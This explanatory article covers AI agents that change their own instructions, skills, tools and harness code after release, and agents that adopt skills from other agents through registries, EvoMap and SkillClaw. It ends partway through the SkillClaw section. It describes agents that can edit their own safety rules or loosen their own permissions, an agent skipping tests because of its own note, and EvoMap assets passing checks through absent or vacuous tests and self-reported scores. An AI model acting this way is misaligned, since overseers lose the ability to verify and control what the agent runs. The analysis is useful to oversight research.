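# AI agents that change themselves and learn from other agents after release

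## What is a self-modifying agent, and what does a release assume?

A self-modifying agent is an AI agent that can change its own instructions, memory, tools or program code while people are using it, so that it behaves differently afterwards. Some of these agents also adopt tools and procedures that other agents wrote. Organisations usually test and approve a version of their software before releasing it, and assume that users will run the version that was tested. This assumption does not hold for an agent that changes itself between releases.

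The idea of a self-modifying agent is older than language models. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces it through EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that stored its problem-solving rules as objects it could edit. Its user had to remove the unproductive rules. The Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber (one of the survey's authors) described in 2003, would rewrite its code only after proving that the change would increase its expected reward. Today's agents edit program code and files of ordinary English without first proving that the changes will help.

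### The parts of an agent

A large language model on its own takes in text and returns text. It becomes part of an agent when software runs it in a loop. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) describes software that sends a prompt to the model, carries out the action requested in the model's output, feeds the result back and calls the model again. The software around the model is called the harness. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, describes an agent as a model plus a harness. Ren and many others call the same layer a "scaffold". *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) distinguishes this meaning of "harness" from two older ones, the test harness, which runs tests on ordinary software, and the evaluation harness, which scores models.

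One example is a hypothetical coding assistant that a programmer runs in a terminal. It has a shell (a command line for running programs on the programmer's machine), a memory file where it keeps notes for itself, and ten skills. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a real product with the same kinds of parts. Anthropic calls Claude Code the harness and Claude the model inside it.

In Agent Skills, an open format that Anthropic originally developed, a skill is a folder that must contain one file with a name, a description and written instructions. The folder may also hold scripts and reference documents. When the assistant starts, it loads only the names and descriptions of its ten skills. If a task such as "prepare a database migration" matches one of them, the harness adds the full instructions to the model's input, and the agent follows them and runs the scripts where needed.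 Adding an eleventh skill therefore only requires a new folder on the disk.

Everything that determines how the assistant behaves at time t makes up its configuration, which can be written as a tuple, an ordered list of parts:

K(t) = (M, H, I, N, T, S, P)

| Part | In the coding assistant | How it can change between releases |
|---|---|---|
| M, model | The language model and its weights, the numbers that training sets | The user switches to another model |
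| H, harness code | The loop, the time limits, and the sandbox that restricts access to files and the network | Someone, or the agent itself, edits the program files |
| I, instructions | The system prompt and a project file of rules | The user or the agent edits the rules |
| N, memory | The notes file | The agent adds or deletes a note |
| T, tools | The shell, a file editor, web search | The user connects another service |
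| S, skills | Ten folders | Anyone with write access adds or edits a folder |
| P, permissions | Rules for which actions run automatically, which need approval and which never run | The user changes mode or edits the settings |

In the broad sense, the harness is everything in the tuple except M, while H stands only for the program code that the other entries don't cover. Published schemes divide the agent differently. Ren and colleagues split it into the model's weights and the scaffold, and divide the scaffold into prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Gertler and colleagues list eight components in the harness alone, because they hold that parts which can fail separately should have separate entries. For example, permissions can fail while the sandbox works, as when a process stays inside its sandbox but deletes everything in the folder it is allowed to work in.

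Instructions are also easy to confuse with permissions. A line in the project file such as "never push to the main branch" influences the model, but the model may fail to follow it. If a permission rule blocks the command, the harness enforces that rule whatever the model outputs. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* makes this distinction for Claude Code and also applies it to the agent's own notes, which influence the model but are not enforced.

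Identifying an agent requires naming its harness as well as its model. Gertler and colleagues cite a test on 50 mobile-app programming tasks in which the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. The test did not control for computing effort, so the sixfold gap does not cleanly measure the harness's contribution, but reporting either score for the model alone would have been misleading.

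Some terms for change follow from the tuple. A runtime change alters K while the agent is in use and outside the release process. It is persistent if it still affects the agent in later sessions. Loosening the permissions for one session is a runtime change that ends with the session, whereas a new line in the memory file persists. Either the user or the agent may be the one making the change, and only in the latter case is the agent modifying itself. Ren and colleagues express self-improvement as an update rule, which in the notation used here reads

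K(t+1) = U(K(1), …, K(t); e(t))

where e(t) is a signal that the agent produced by running, such as a failed test, a critique of its own work or a proposed edit, and U is the mechanism that commits a durable change on the strength of it. The formula is neutral about quality. Nothing in U guarantees that K(t+1) is better than K(t), or that anyone looked at it.

### How a software release works

Suppose the company behind the assistant wants the harness to shorten long command output before passing it to the model. An engineer edits the code and records the edit in a version control system, a database that stores every change with its author and date. A colleague reviews the change and approves it. A build server then turns the approved source code into an installable program with a version number, say 2.4, and automated tests run on that build. Some tests check single functions. Others, for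 an agent, give it sample tasks it must complete or harmful requests it must refuse. The tests are mainly meant to catch regressions, which are behaviours that worked in version 2.3 and no longer do.

If the tests pass, the company gives version 2.4 to a small share of its users, watches error rates and complaints, and then widens the share. This is called a staged rollout. If something goes wrong, the company rolls back by reinstalling version 2.3. Engineers call the automation of this process CI/CD. Continuous integration merges, builds and tests each recorded change, and continuous delivery prepares the tested build for users and releases it.

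Models can go through a similar series of steps. Snowflake's *Continuous Training in Machine Learning* describes a workflow that may sit idle for a week, start a training job on Monday night and produce a candidate model several hours later. The candidate replaces the production model only if it meets the organisation's criteria, and the team can keep a record of the training data, the version and the test results.

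A release process works because each step passes a specific edit or program to the next. The reviewer approves a particular edit, the tests run on the program built from that edit, and users install that program. Rollback also requires a known earlier version.

### The static release assumption

Let time 0 be the moment of a release, K(0) the configuration that the developer tested, and r the time of the next release. The static release assumption is then

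K(t) = K(0) for every t with 0 ≤ t < r.

The configuration in use is the one that was tested, until someone issues a new release. At time r, the developer tests and ships a new configuration, which then stays in use until the next release.

A release also assumes that a single test result describes every user's copy. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026) call these two assumptions temporal and user invariance in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, and argue that current evaluation practice relies on both.

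The assumption is only that the probability distribution of the agent's answers to a given question stays the same. The answers themselves can vary, because language models sample them from that distribution. Accuracy can also change. Snowflake cites a study in which 91% of 128 pairings of models and data sets lost accuracy over time. This can happen to an unchanged model because the world it makes predictions about has changed.

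The assumption is false for the coding assistant almost from the start. The company tested version 2.4 without this programmer's project rules and without any notes. A spreadsheet program also opens files its makers never saw, but it treats them as data and computes sums the same way, whereas a sentence in the assistant's memory file can change which commands it runs. Suppose the assistant notes on Monday that the integration tests time out and that it should run only the quick tests before saving code. On Tuesday a new session loads the note, and the assistant skips a check it performed when the company tested it, though the version number is still 2.4. Gertler and colleagues therefore want two kinds of record, one of what shipped in the release and one of the configuration at the start of a run and the material changes made during it. They conclude from Claude Code's public documentation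 that it does not itself produce the run-level record.

### Four levels of adaptation

Pacchiardi and colleagues sort AI systems into levels by what adapts after release. They describe a system by its internal state z, which can include earlier messages, memories and weights, and treat its output for an input x as a draw from a distribution p(· | z, x). The levels differ in which parts of z can change and for how long.

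A *frozen* system has a constant z. Earlier queries don't affect how it answers later ones, so the output distribution depends on x alone. The coding assistant would be frozen only if it kept no notes and forgot each message before reading the next.

A system that *adapts within a session* accumulates information in its context window, the text that the model can take into account at one time. If the programmer mentions that the tests are in an unusual folder, the assistant looks there for the rest of the afternoon. A new session begins without that conversation. However, Anthropic lets users of Claude Code reopen an old session with its history. Information can also be lost within a session, because the harness condenses long conversations into a summary that can omit detailed instructions from early on.

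A system that *adapts through stored files* saves information outside its context window and reads it again later. The assistant belongs in this category because of its memory file and ten skills. Claude Code's corresponding feature, auto memory, is on by default. It loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the notes, whichever limit comes first, at the start of every session.

A system that *adapts through changed parameters or architecture* can change the most thoroughly. Pacchiardi and colleagues call this level "parameter-based", but they count both the model's weights and the connections between the system's parts as parameters. An assistant that used its shell to rewrite its own control loop would therefore belong at this level even if its weights stayed the same. The assistant in the example can do this only if its permissions and sandbox let it edit the harness files.

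Adaptation within a session only partly fits the static release assumption. The system changes, but K stays the same because it excludes the conversation in progress. Ren and colleagues also treat the conversation as temporary state, which the agent typically discards when a task ends. A tester can account for this kind of adaptation by starting from K(0) and holding long conversations. Once the agent adapts through stored files, the starting point itself changes, and does so differently for each user. This is the root cause of the problem, discussed later, of evaluations that lapse.

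### New versions, changed files and changed weights

People say that an assistant "got an update" or "learned something" about events that have little in common.

When the developer issues a new model version, the weights change, but the change arrives as a numbered release that can be tested first. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude such versions from what they call continual learning, along with fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) that a user orders once. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) bases the boundary on who controls the update. In the conventional arrangement, human engineers choose the data and schedule the training.

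The stored files can change while the weights stay fixed, as with Monday's note about the slow tests. The same model then behaves differently, without any training, because the harness gives it different text.

The weights of a deployed system may also change because of what happens in use, without a developer preparing a new version. Patel calls this continual learning in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, whose title describes it as still to come. Praising a chatbot during a conversation is not an example, because it doesn't change the weights. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains one technical obstacle, catastrophic forgetting, in which training a neural network on something new tends to overwrite what it learned before.

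Deployed agents still appear to change at runtime mostly through changes to their stored files. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe memory features as already widely used, and weight modification after deployment as a subject of research. Commercial accounts from the second half of 2026 are consistent with this. Salesforce advertises a "frozen-weight" improvement loop, in which an agent built on a fixed model improves through cycles of observation, diagnosis, simulation and human input. *What Makes an Agent Self-Evolving?* (Wang, 2026) starts from the premise that an agent can get better at its job without a new model. These sources don't include a count of changes, so "mostly" is a judgement about products and research practice. That judgement could soon be out of date, since an Anthropic researcher quoted in Transformer predicted that 2026 would bring a satisfying solution to continual learning.

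The hardest case for the static release assumption is Composer, a model from the code editor company Cursor. *Real-time RL for Composer* reports that Cursor trains the model on real use of the product, with a new checkpoint, or saved set of weights, every five hours. According to Daily Dose of Data Science, which dates the account to March 2026, Cursor combines user interactions into reward signals for the training. Use does change the weights, but Cursor trains and ships each checkpoint centrally, and no programmer's copy retrains itself. Composer is therefore better understood as a product with a very short release cycle. The assumption can hold for its weights between checkpoints, with r equal to about five hours.

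Changes to a file follow no such schedule. Ren and colleagues describe changes to the scaffold as typically faster and easier to reverse than changes to the weights. The assistant's note took effect at the next session, and the programmer could delete it quickly if someone knew it was there.

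## How does an agent extend itself while it runs?

The coding assistant's note about slow tests changed one line in a text file. An agent can also write itself a skill, connect a new tool or edit the code that runs it. These changes differ in how much of the agent's configuration they change and how soon they affect its behaviour.

| Change | What the agent writes | Location | When it takes effect | Persistence |
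|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and standing instructions | Sentences | Text files in the agent's workspace or project folder | At the next turn or the next session, depending on when the harness loads the file | Lasts until someone edits or deletes the file |
| New skill | A folder with instructions and sometimes scripts | A skills folder in the project or the user's account | Often within the same session | Lasts until someone removes the folder |
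| New tool | A script, or a settings entry that names a tool server | The agent's disk; a server keeps its own list of tools | A script works at once; a server's tools appear when the harness fetches the list | The script or entry lasts, but the server's operator can change the tools behind the entry |
| Harness code | Program code | The harness's own files | Usually after a restart | Lasts if the edited version replaces the old one |

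### Notes and standing instructions

OpenClaw is an open-source program that connects an agent to messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Discord and keeps it running between conversations. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, from Northeastern University's Bau Lab, describes the plain text files that shape such an agent's behaviour. SOUL.md sets out its personality and values. AGENTS.md is an operating manual, with safety rules and advice on when to speak in a group chat. TOOLS.md holds notes about the local environment. The agent also keeps a daily log and occasionally copies the important parts into MEMORY.md, its long-term memory.

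The agent can edit all of these files, including the safety rules in AGENTS.md, and the edits need no build or deployment step. OpenClaw inserts AGENTS.md and TOOLS.md into the model's input at every turn, that is, each time the agent responds to a message or wakes up on a schedule. An edit to AGENTS.md should therefore take effect at the next turn, even in the middle of a conversation. The agent itself reads MEMORY.md and the daily logs at the start of a session, because of an instruction in AGENTS.md. If the agent deleted that instruction, later sessions could start without its long-term memory, even though the file would still be on disk.

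These edits can also happen when nobody is using the agent. OpenClaw wakes it about every 30 minutes to check email or do maintenance. Bau Lab reports that its agents once repaired a broken email connection and updated their settings at 3 a.m. without being asked.

### Skills that an agent writes or finds

A note in a file that the harness always loads takes up space in the model's input even when the task doesn't need it. The Agent Skills format saves most of that space by loading a procedure in parts. Each skill is a folder that must contain a file called SKILL.md and may also hold assets such as templates, according to Agent Skills' *Specification*. The format became an open standard in December 2025, according to an update to Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025).

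*Developer's Guide to Building ADK Agents with Skills* (Nigam and Saboo, 2026) describes how agents built with Google's Agent Development Kit load skills in stages. At the start, the harness loads each skill's name and description, which take about 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or part of one). The agent then calls a tool to fetch a skill's full instructions, which should take fewer than 5,000 tokens. If the instructions refer to another file, such as a style guide, the agent calls a second tool to read it.

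Cloudflare's *Agent Skills* describes similar tools for the company's own agents, plus one that runs a skill's scripts. Nigam and Saboo calculate that an agent with ten skills starts with about 1,000 tokens of descriptions, compared with 10,000 for a single prompt containing all the instructions. The saving shrinks as the agent loads skills, but an unused skill adds so few tokens that an agent can collect many of them. Each new description still enters every later call to the model, so it can influence tasks for which the agent never opens the full instructions.

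Nigam and Saboo also use this mechanism to let an agent write skills, in a pattern they call the "skill factory". The developer supplies a skill creator, a skill with instructions for writing other skills. It comes with two reference documents, the format's specification and a finished example. In their demonstration, the user asks for a skill that reviews Python code for security vulnerabilities. The agent loads the skill creator, reads both documents and writes a SKILL.md with steps for checking input validation, authentication and cryptography. Once the file is in a skill folder, the toolkit loads it with the same function it uses for human-written skills.

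Nigam and Saboo say such an agent can expand its capabilities without human intervention. However, in their skill creator, they instruct the agent to output a file that the user can save, and they recommend that a person review and test it. An agent with write access to the skills folder could save the file itself, and the review would then happen only if something outside the agent enforced it.

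Commercial products have adopted parts of this pattern. Replit's *Use agent skills* suggests asking the company's coding agent to turn a conversation into a skill, for example after a long debugging session. Replit's *Use a skill* explains that installed skills go into a project folder and remain available in later chats.

An agent can also install a skill that already exists. Seroter (2026), in *You can just find and use agent skills mid-session*, tried this in Google Antigravity, a coding tool. While planning a web application, he asked the agent to find a Google skill for choosing an architecture and store it locally. The agent downloaded the skill into the project folder, and Antigravity listed it as active in the same session. He then asked for the best skills for Go programmers, without saying where to look. The agent offered three options, and Seroter chose one because he knew its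 author.

In both cases a person decided that the agent needed a skill. Seroter's last example leaves more of that decision to the agent. He built a "seed skill" that contains a list of Google's database skills, criteria for choosing among them and a script that downloads the chosen one. After he and the agent chose Firestore as the database, he told the agent to use the seed skill to fetch only the Firestore skill. The seed skill's instructions also tell the agent to download and install skills whenever a database question calls for them. A tester who examined the project before that conversation would have found the seed skill but not the Firestore instructions that the agent later followed.

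### Tools that appear during a session

An agent with a shell can make a tool by writing a script and running it. Other tools run on separate servers, which agents can reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside systems. The harness, or a component of it, acts as the client and requests a list of the server's tools. The server returns each tool's name, description and accepted inputs. The harness passes this information to the model and forwards any call the model requests to the server.

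The server's list can change while the agent is working. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification issued on 28 July 2026, sets out the sequence:

1. The server declares that it can announce changes to its list.
2. The client opens a stream for notifications and subscribes to changes in the tool list.
3. When the list changes, the server sends a notification. The message only reports that something changed and does not contain the new tools.
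4. The client requests the list again and receives the current set.

A client that does not subscribe can use the time limit sent with each list, which is five minutes in the specification's example. Model Context Protocol's *TTL for list results* calls this limit an estimate because the server may change its tools before the time runs out. An agent can therefore work from an outdated list for a while.

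The specification also restricts why a server's tool list may change. A server may show different tools to users with different access rights, but it must not vary the list by connection or change it as a side effect of another request on the connection. The ban on varying the list by connection is new since the November 2025 version, according to the changelog in Model Context Protocol (2026). The current rules appear to exclude a design in which the server first offers only a search tool and adds others after the agent calls it. A user had asked for support for this design in a thread on Cursor's forum, *MCP*, after finding that Cursor's command-line tool ignored notifications until a restart.

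An agent that needs more tools can connect another server by adding an entry to a settings file, if it has permission to edit that file. Seroter found that this usually required a new session or a copy of the current one, and he attributed this requirement to the messages that the client and server exchange when a session starts. Model Context Protocol (2026) announced that the July specification removed this exchange. A month later, Seroter wrote that most existing servers did not yet support working without it.

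A server's operator can change an agent's configuration at runtime by adding a tool. This happens without the agent modifying itself or the user doing anything, and every file on the user's machine may stay the same. The specification recommends that applications show which tools the model can use and let a person refuse any call. These measures give users a chance to notice a new tool, but they are less useful when an agent runs unattended.

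### Changes to the program code

Harness code determines how messages reach the agent, the order in which checks run and what happens to a tool's output. In *MOSS*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that notes and skills cannot repair a fault in this code. For example, if the harness sends a message to the wrong conversation, a better prompt will not correct the routing. An agent that can change its code can fix such faults and change behaviour that no instruction file controls.

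The Darwin Gödel Machine does this in a search that runs before anyone deploys the agent. It replaces the proof that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine required with a test on programming tasks. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, begin with one simple coding agent that has a shell, a file editor and a model with fixed weights. The system then repeats these steps:

1. It selects a parent from an archive of earlier agents. A high score raises an agent's chance of selection and a large number of offspring lowers it, but no agent's chance falls to zero.
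2. The parent examines the logs of its own test run and proposes a feature to add.
3. The parent writes the feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent. If it runs and can still edit code, it enters the archive, even with a lower score than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on a subset of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 programming problems from real software projects. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The original editor could only view or replace whole files, so the agents gave themselves one that could show selected lines and replace short passages. They also added a procedure that makes several attempts at a task and uses a model to choose the best one.

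The search used test scores to choose among agents, so some of the gain could be specific to the tasks used for selection. To check this, Zhang and colleagues tested the best agent from the SWE-bench run on Polyglot, whose tasks had played no part in that search. It scored 28.9%, about twice the starting agent's 14.2%, which means much of the improvement carried over to those tasks.

The agents could not change the model, the archive or the rule for selecting parents. They all ran in sandboxes, and the researchers did not deploy them. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. Ren and colleagues describe a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides the search by measuring how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. A search of this kind produces a candidate for K(0), which a developer could test and release like any other version, so it does not in itself break the static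 release assumption.

Live-SWE-agent (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) writes new tools for itself while it works on a task. Its harness is about 100 lines long and gives the model only a shell. The agent receives a code project and a description of a problem. At each step, it either runs a command or writes a script to use as a new tool. After each result, the harness prompts the agent to reflect on its work so far and decide whether another tool would help. This continues until the agent submits a solution.

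One of the resulting tools edits files and prints a warning if it cannot find the text it should replace. The standard shell command for the same job reports success even if it changes nothing, which can mislead the agent. Another tool displays library catalogue records in readable form and is useful for little beyond the problem that prompted it.

With Gemini 3 Pro, Live-SWE-agent solved 77.4% of SWE-bench Verified, against 74.2% for the same harness without the added instructions, a difference of 16 problems out of 500. In a smaller experiment with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the agent solved 31 of 50 problems without tool creation, 32 when only the opening prompt mentioned it, and 38 when a reminder also followed each step. The reminders raised the average number of tools per problem only from 2.92 to 3.28, so part of the benefit may have come from the reflection they prompted. The method also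 depends on the model's ability. GPT-5-Nano, a much weaker model, fell from 44% to 14% because it often got stuck in a loop while trying to make tools.

In these experiments, the system added scripts but left its control loop alone, although Xia and colleagues describe it as evolving its own scaffold. In the notation for configurations, it changed T but not H. The changes were temporary because the researchers discarded each modified agent when its task ended. They propose saving useful tools as skills for later tasks, which would make the changes persistent.

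MOSS edits the harness of an agent that is already in use. Cai and colleagues demonstrate it on OpenClaw, which they run in a container, an isolated environment that holds a program and the software it needs. One cycle proceeds as follows:

1. A scheduled scan looks for poor answers in recent conversations. The user can also flag an answer. MOSS collects these cases in a batch.
2. A separate coding agent, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, locates the cause in the harness code and writes a plan. After a review of the plan, it makes the change, and a review of the code follows.
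3. MOSS builds a candidate version and starts temporary containers in which that version attempts the failed tasks several times.
4. The coding agent scores the new answers on the same criteria as the old ones. It then decides whether the batch is fixed, needs more work or cannot be fixed by changing the harness.
5. If the batch is fixed, the user receives a message and can approve the new version.
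6. A supervising program outside the container replaces the old version and checks the new one for up to 90 seconds. Unless the new version passes three checks in a row, the supervisor restores the last version that worked.

The agent's conversations, memory and login details are stored separately, so they survive the replacement. Here, "self" means the whole installation, because the coding agent that makes the edits is a different program from the agent that talks to the user.

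Cai and colleagues tested one MOSS cycle on four business-auditing tasks with the model DeepSeek V3.2. The average score rose from 0.25 to 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1, but only one of the four tasks averaged above the pass mark of 0.75. The researchers used the same four tasks to guide the change and to measure it, so the result shows that MOSS could improve performance on the tasks it was given. They did not measure whether the new code worsened performance on other tasks. For this run, they had the system grant the user's approval automatically.

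The MOSS paper claims that code changes are more reliable than text changes because they do not depend on the model's compliance. MOSS's own fix only partly supports this. Some of the 177 lines it added to the harness block a type of shell command that had mixed several results together, and this block works whatever the model does. Other lines insert a hint into the model's input after certain results, but the model may ignore the hint. In two of the four tasks, the paper credits the hint with closing the largest gap.

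Cai and colleagues compare five deployed self-changing systems and present MOSS as the only one that can edit its harness. Another of the five, Hermes Agent, has a companion project that their bibliography describes as evolving code as well as skills and prompts. Harness editing may therefore be less unusual among deployed agents than the comparison suggests.

### How system access limits self-change

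Even a capable model cannot make a change that its environment prevents. For example, three versions of the coding assistant could use the same model and differ only in their access to the machine.

The first assistant can only read files. It can follow a skill that someone else installed, and it can adapt to what the programmer tells it during a session. It cannot save anything, so its own actions change nothing beyond the session. Cloudflare's defaults for skill scripts are close to this. A developer must switch on script execution, and the scripts then have read-only access to the workspace and no network connection unless the developer allows one. Even a read-only assistant can differ from the tested version if a person edits its files or a tool server changes its list of tools.

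The second assistant can also write to its own instruction files, so it can keep notes, revise its standing rules and write text-only skills. These changes persist and can alter how it uses every tool it already has, as the note about slow tests did. It cannot run new software. If the folders it can write to include the settings file for tool servers, it can connect new tools, and if they include the permission rules, it can loosen its own restrictions.

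The third assistant has a shell and a package installer, which is a program that downloads and sets up other software. Bau Lab's agents had this kind of access. When they needed email, they installed a program that connects to Proton Mail, configured it and wrote down the procedure so that they could repeat it after a restart. When a restart removed software libraries that their browser needed, they reinstalled the libraries and wrote a script to prevent the problem from recurring. The lab presents these cases as anecdotes and gives no count of failed attempts.

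A shell also weakens restrictions on individual tools. An assistant without its file editor can still create files with shell commands, so the sandbox has to control which folders any program can write to. Whether the third assistant can edit its own harness depends on where that code is stored. MOSS needs its supervising program because a container cannot start its own replacement after it has shut down. If an operator keeps both the harness code and the power to restart the harness outside the container, the agent can install software inside the container but cannot replace its own harness.

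## How do agents take over tools and strategies from other agents?

An agent can write its own skills or copy them from a peer, meaning any other agent, whether the same owner or a stranger runs it. The copy becomes part of the agent's configuration, usually as a skill, a tool or a note in memory.

Agents take over tools and strategies from other agents through four channels. A public registry is an online catalogue from which people and agents download skills. On an exchange network, the agent's own software searches for solutions that other agents have published. With a shared pool, one operator collects experience from many agents, revises their skills and sends every agent the new versions. Agents can also describe techniques to one another in messages or forum posts.

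| Channel | Who chooses the change | Whether a person sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Public registry | Usually the user, or an agent with permission to search and install | Yes, if a person runs or approves the installation |
| Exchange network | The agent's software, using search results and a quality score | Only if the operator reviews each step |
| Shared pool | A central program, on behalf of every agent | Not in normal use, unless the operator inspects the updates |
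| Messages and posts | The agent that reads the message, or its owner | A person can read a public post but may not notice what the agent did with it |

### Public registries

Vercel, which hosts web applications, runs a registry called skills.sh. Vercel's *Introducing skills, the open agent skills ecosystem* explains that a user installs a package by typing one command with the package's name, and that the command works for more than a dozen coding agents. OpenClaw has its own registry, ClawHub.

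Skills.sh has grown quickly. In February 2026, *Skills Night* (Qu, 2026) reported over 69,000 skills and 2 million installations. In October, *Agent Skills* (Jones, 2026), from the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body that now hosts the skill format, reported over 1 million published skills, nearly 280 million installations, and support for the format on more than 70 agent platforms. If both installation counts use the same definition, installations grew about 140-fold in eight months, while the number of skills grew about 15-fold.

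These figures don't measure how often agents learn from one another, because people may have written or chosen the skills. Jones presents the format as a way for people to share what they know about their work. At Brainlabs, one company she describes, employees submit skills through the workspace app Notion, and other people review them before any agent receives them.

An agent with a shell can install a skill with the same command a person would use. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *狂揽2.4万星标* (2026), described a shift in July from people installing skills to agents looking for them. Seroter's seed skill, which told an agent to download database instructions when it needed them, is a small example. An installation total doesn't separate installations by people from those by agents, and it may also include installations by scripts that set up the same skills on every new machine.

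Agents do not always use the skills they have installed, and their other instructions help determine whether they do. Vercel gave a coding agent a skill with up-to-date documentation for a programming framework. According to The Decoder's *A simple text file beats complex skill systems for AI coding agents*, the agent did not open the skill in 56% of cases. When Vercel explicitly told the agent to use the skill, it did so more than 95% of the time.

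### How EvoMap exchanges solutions

EvoMap is a network in which each agent's software searches for what other agents have shared and often chooses what to use. *Behind EvoMap* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the network's two parts: a program called Evolver that runs alongside each agent, and a central server called the Hub that stores what the agents share.

EvoMap calls the things it exchanges assets. Each has three components, which a timeout error in a program can illustrate:

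- A *Gene* is a general guide to a type of task. It specifies when the guide applies, what the agent must not do and which tests must pass. A Gene for timeout errors might tell the agent to inspect the program's network requests, forbid changes to the version history and require the project's tests to succeed.
- A *Capsule* is a specific solution that follows a Gene. It contains the code that fixed the timeout, the exact error message that should trigger its reuse and a record of how well it has worked.
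- An *EvolutionEvent* records the change that produced the Capsule, including the number of lines modified, and links the Capsule to its Gene.

When the agent has a new task, the process goes as follows:

1. The agent searches its local store for a matching asset.
2. If it finds nothing suitable, it sends the query to the Hub, which looks for assets with a similar function.
3. If the Hub has no match either, the agent writes a new solution.
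4. Evolver runs the Gene's tests on the agent's own machine. If any test fails, it undoes the change. If all of them pass, it saves the Capsule and records an EvolutionEvent.
5. If the operator has enabled sharing, the agent uploads the asset.
6. The Hub rejects assets that closely resemble existing ones and hides the rest until their quality score reaches 25. It then promotes them, which means that other agents can find and download them.

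The Hub recalculates the quality score every hour. EvoMap calls it the Genetic Desirability Index, or GDI:

GDI = 0.35 × intrinsic + 0.30 × usage + 0.20 × social + 0.15 × freshness

The usage component reflects how often other agents download the asset and apply it successfully. The social component comes from their votes. Freshness falls while nobody uses the asset. The intrinsic component averages six values: the publishing agent's confidence in the solution, its number of consecutive successes, the size of the code change (smaller changes score higher), the number of trigger conditions, the length of the summary and the publisher's reputation. The publishing agent reports the first five values.

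Whether a person takes part depends on the settings. According to EvoMap's *Evolver* (2026), the program works without the Hub, and its basic output is a prompt that the user can copy into an agent. Inside OpenClaw, the harness can carry out Evolver's directives automatically. In review mode, Evolver waits for a person to confirm each change. When an operator imports assets with a particular script, Evolver keeps them in a separate area until someone runs a second command with an option that marks them as validated. An agent with shell access could in principle run that command too.

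### How much EvoMap's agents reuse

Ye and colleagues collected the Hub's data from 11 February to 30 March 2026. They recorded 128,054 agents and more than 1.5 million assets, split almost equally between Genes and Capsules. Of these assets, 98% had never been downloaded. The platform recorded at least one successful reuse for 97% of the Capsules that agents did download.

Adoption between agents on EvoMap is common but very concentrated. Although agents did not adopt 98% of the assets, the remaining 2% comes to roughly 30,000. Among these, assets with an unusual function averaged 247 downloads, and assets that resembled many others averaged 648. These averages imply at least 7 million downloads, though the same agent may account for many of them. Most of the downloads went to a few assets, since Capsules averaging three downloads already ranked in the 99th percentile.

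Several things could explain why other agents used so few assets. About 59% were too specific to group with any others, so another agent may never have had the same problem. Most were also new, since agents had created 73% of them in the last 30 days of the study. Some users complained that the Hub was often offline. Among similar assets, agents mostly downloaded the ones that had appeared first.

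EvoMap's rewards probably contributed as well. Agents earn credits, which they can spend on publishing and downloading. An agent earns 20 credits when the Hub promotes one of its assets, and 2 for each download of an asset with a score between 21 and 40. Promotion of such an asset therefore earns as much as ten downloads, even if nobody needs the asset. The Hub promoted 75% of all assets, and the most active tenth of agents accounted for 82% of the promotions. One user described running two AI systems in parallel to collect credits, one to produce material and the other to review and publish it.

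### What self-reported tests are worth

Step 4 is supposed to guarantee that a shared solution works. To check the tests, Ye and colleagues first searched the Genes for commands that succeed whatever the solution does, such as printing the word "ok". They then ran the remaining tests in an empty sandbox, without the Capsule. A real test should fail there because the code it needs is missing.

The paper found no tests in 66.0% of the Genes and only meaningless ones in another 18.2%. Together these make up its headline figure that over 84% of approved assets bypass the quality checks. The abstract attributes the whole 84% to "vacuous tests", but most of these Genes had no tests. The remaining 15.8% may also include Genes with poor tests, since a test can fail in an empty sandbox without being able to detect a faulty solution.

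The quality score doesn't make up for the missing tests. Other agents had cast no votes on 99% of the assets, and 99% had a usage score below 0.1. The differences between scores came mainly from the intrinsic component, most of which the publisher self-reports.

Ye and colleagues tested how easily a publisher could exploit this. They registered new agents and uploaded rewritten abstracts of academic papers, labelled as tests, with different claims about confidence, past successes and the size of the code change. With claims typical of the platform, the uploads scored an average of 38.6, higher than 65% of promoted Capsules. With the best possible claims, the average rose to 40.2, higher than 75%. Exaggeration added only 1.6 points. A more serious weakness is that abstracts, which fix nothing, outscored most promoted Capsules with only typical claims.

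Even uploads with the worst possible claims scored 23.9 points, just short of the 25 needed for promotion. Subtracting the intrinsic part from each of the three averages leaves about 17.5 points, which an upload received regardless of its claims. A new asset would therefore need an intrinsic score of only about 0.21 out of 1 to reach the threshold, which is consistent with the Hub's high promotion rate.

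EvoMap also asks other agents to check assets. It says that every connected copy of Evolver does this by default, fetching a few assets at a time, running their test commands and reporting the results. This would expose a publisher who falsely claimed that a test had passed, but not one who wrote a meaningless test, because the agents run the publisher's own commands. Evolver permits only commands that begin with the name of one of three standard programming tools. This blocks many dangerous commands but still allows meaningless tests, such as requesting a tool's version number, which almost always succeeds.

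### SkillClaw and the shared pool

On EvoMap, each agent decides whether to download an asset, whereas SkillClaw, a system from Alibaba, decides centrally and sends the result to every agent. In *SkillClaw*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that one user rarely produces enough evidence to tell a general improvement from a fix for a single case. If the same skill succeeds for some users and fails for others, comparing their sessions can show where it goes wrong.

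The system works in a daily cycle:

1. *Use.* During the day, people give tasks to their own agents, which all have the same set of skills.
2. *Pooled evidence.* SkillClaw records each session, including the user's requests, the agent's actions, the error messages and the final answer. It groups the sessions by the skills the agents used, and puts sessions without any skill in a separate group.
3. *Revision.* A separate agent, the evolver, compares the successes and failures in each group. It can revise the skill, write a new one or leave things as they are.
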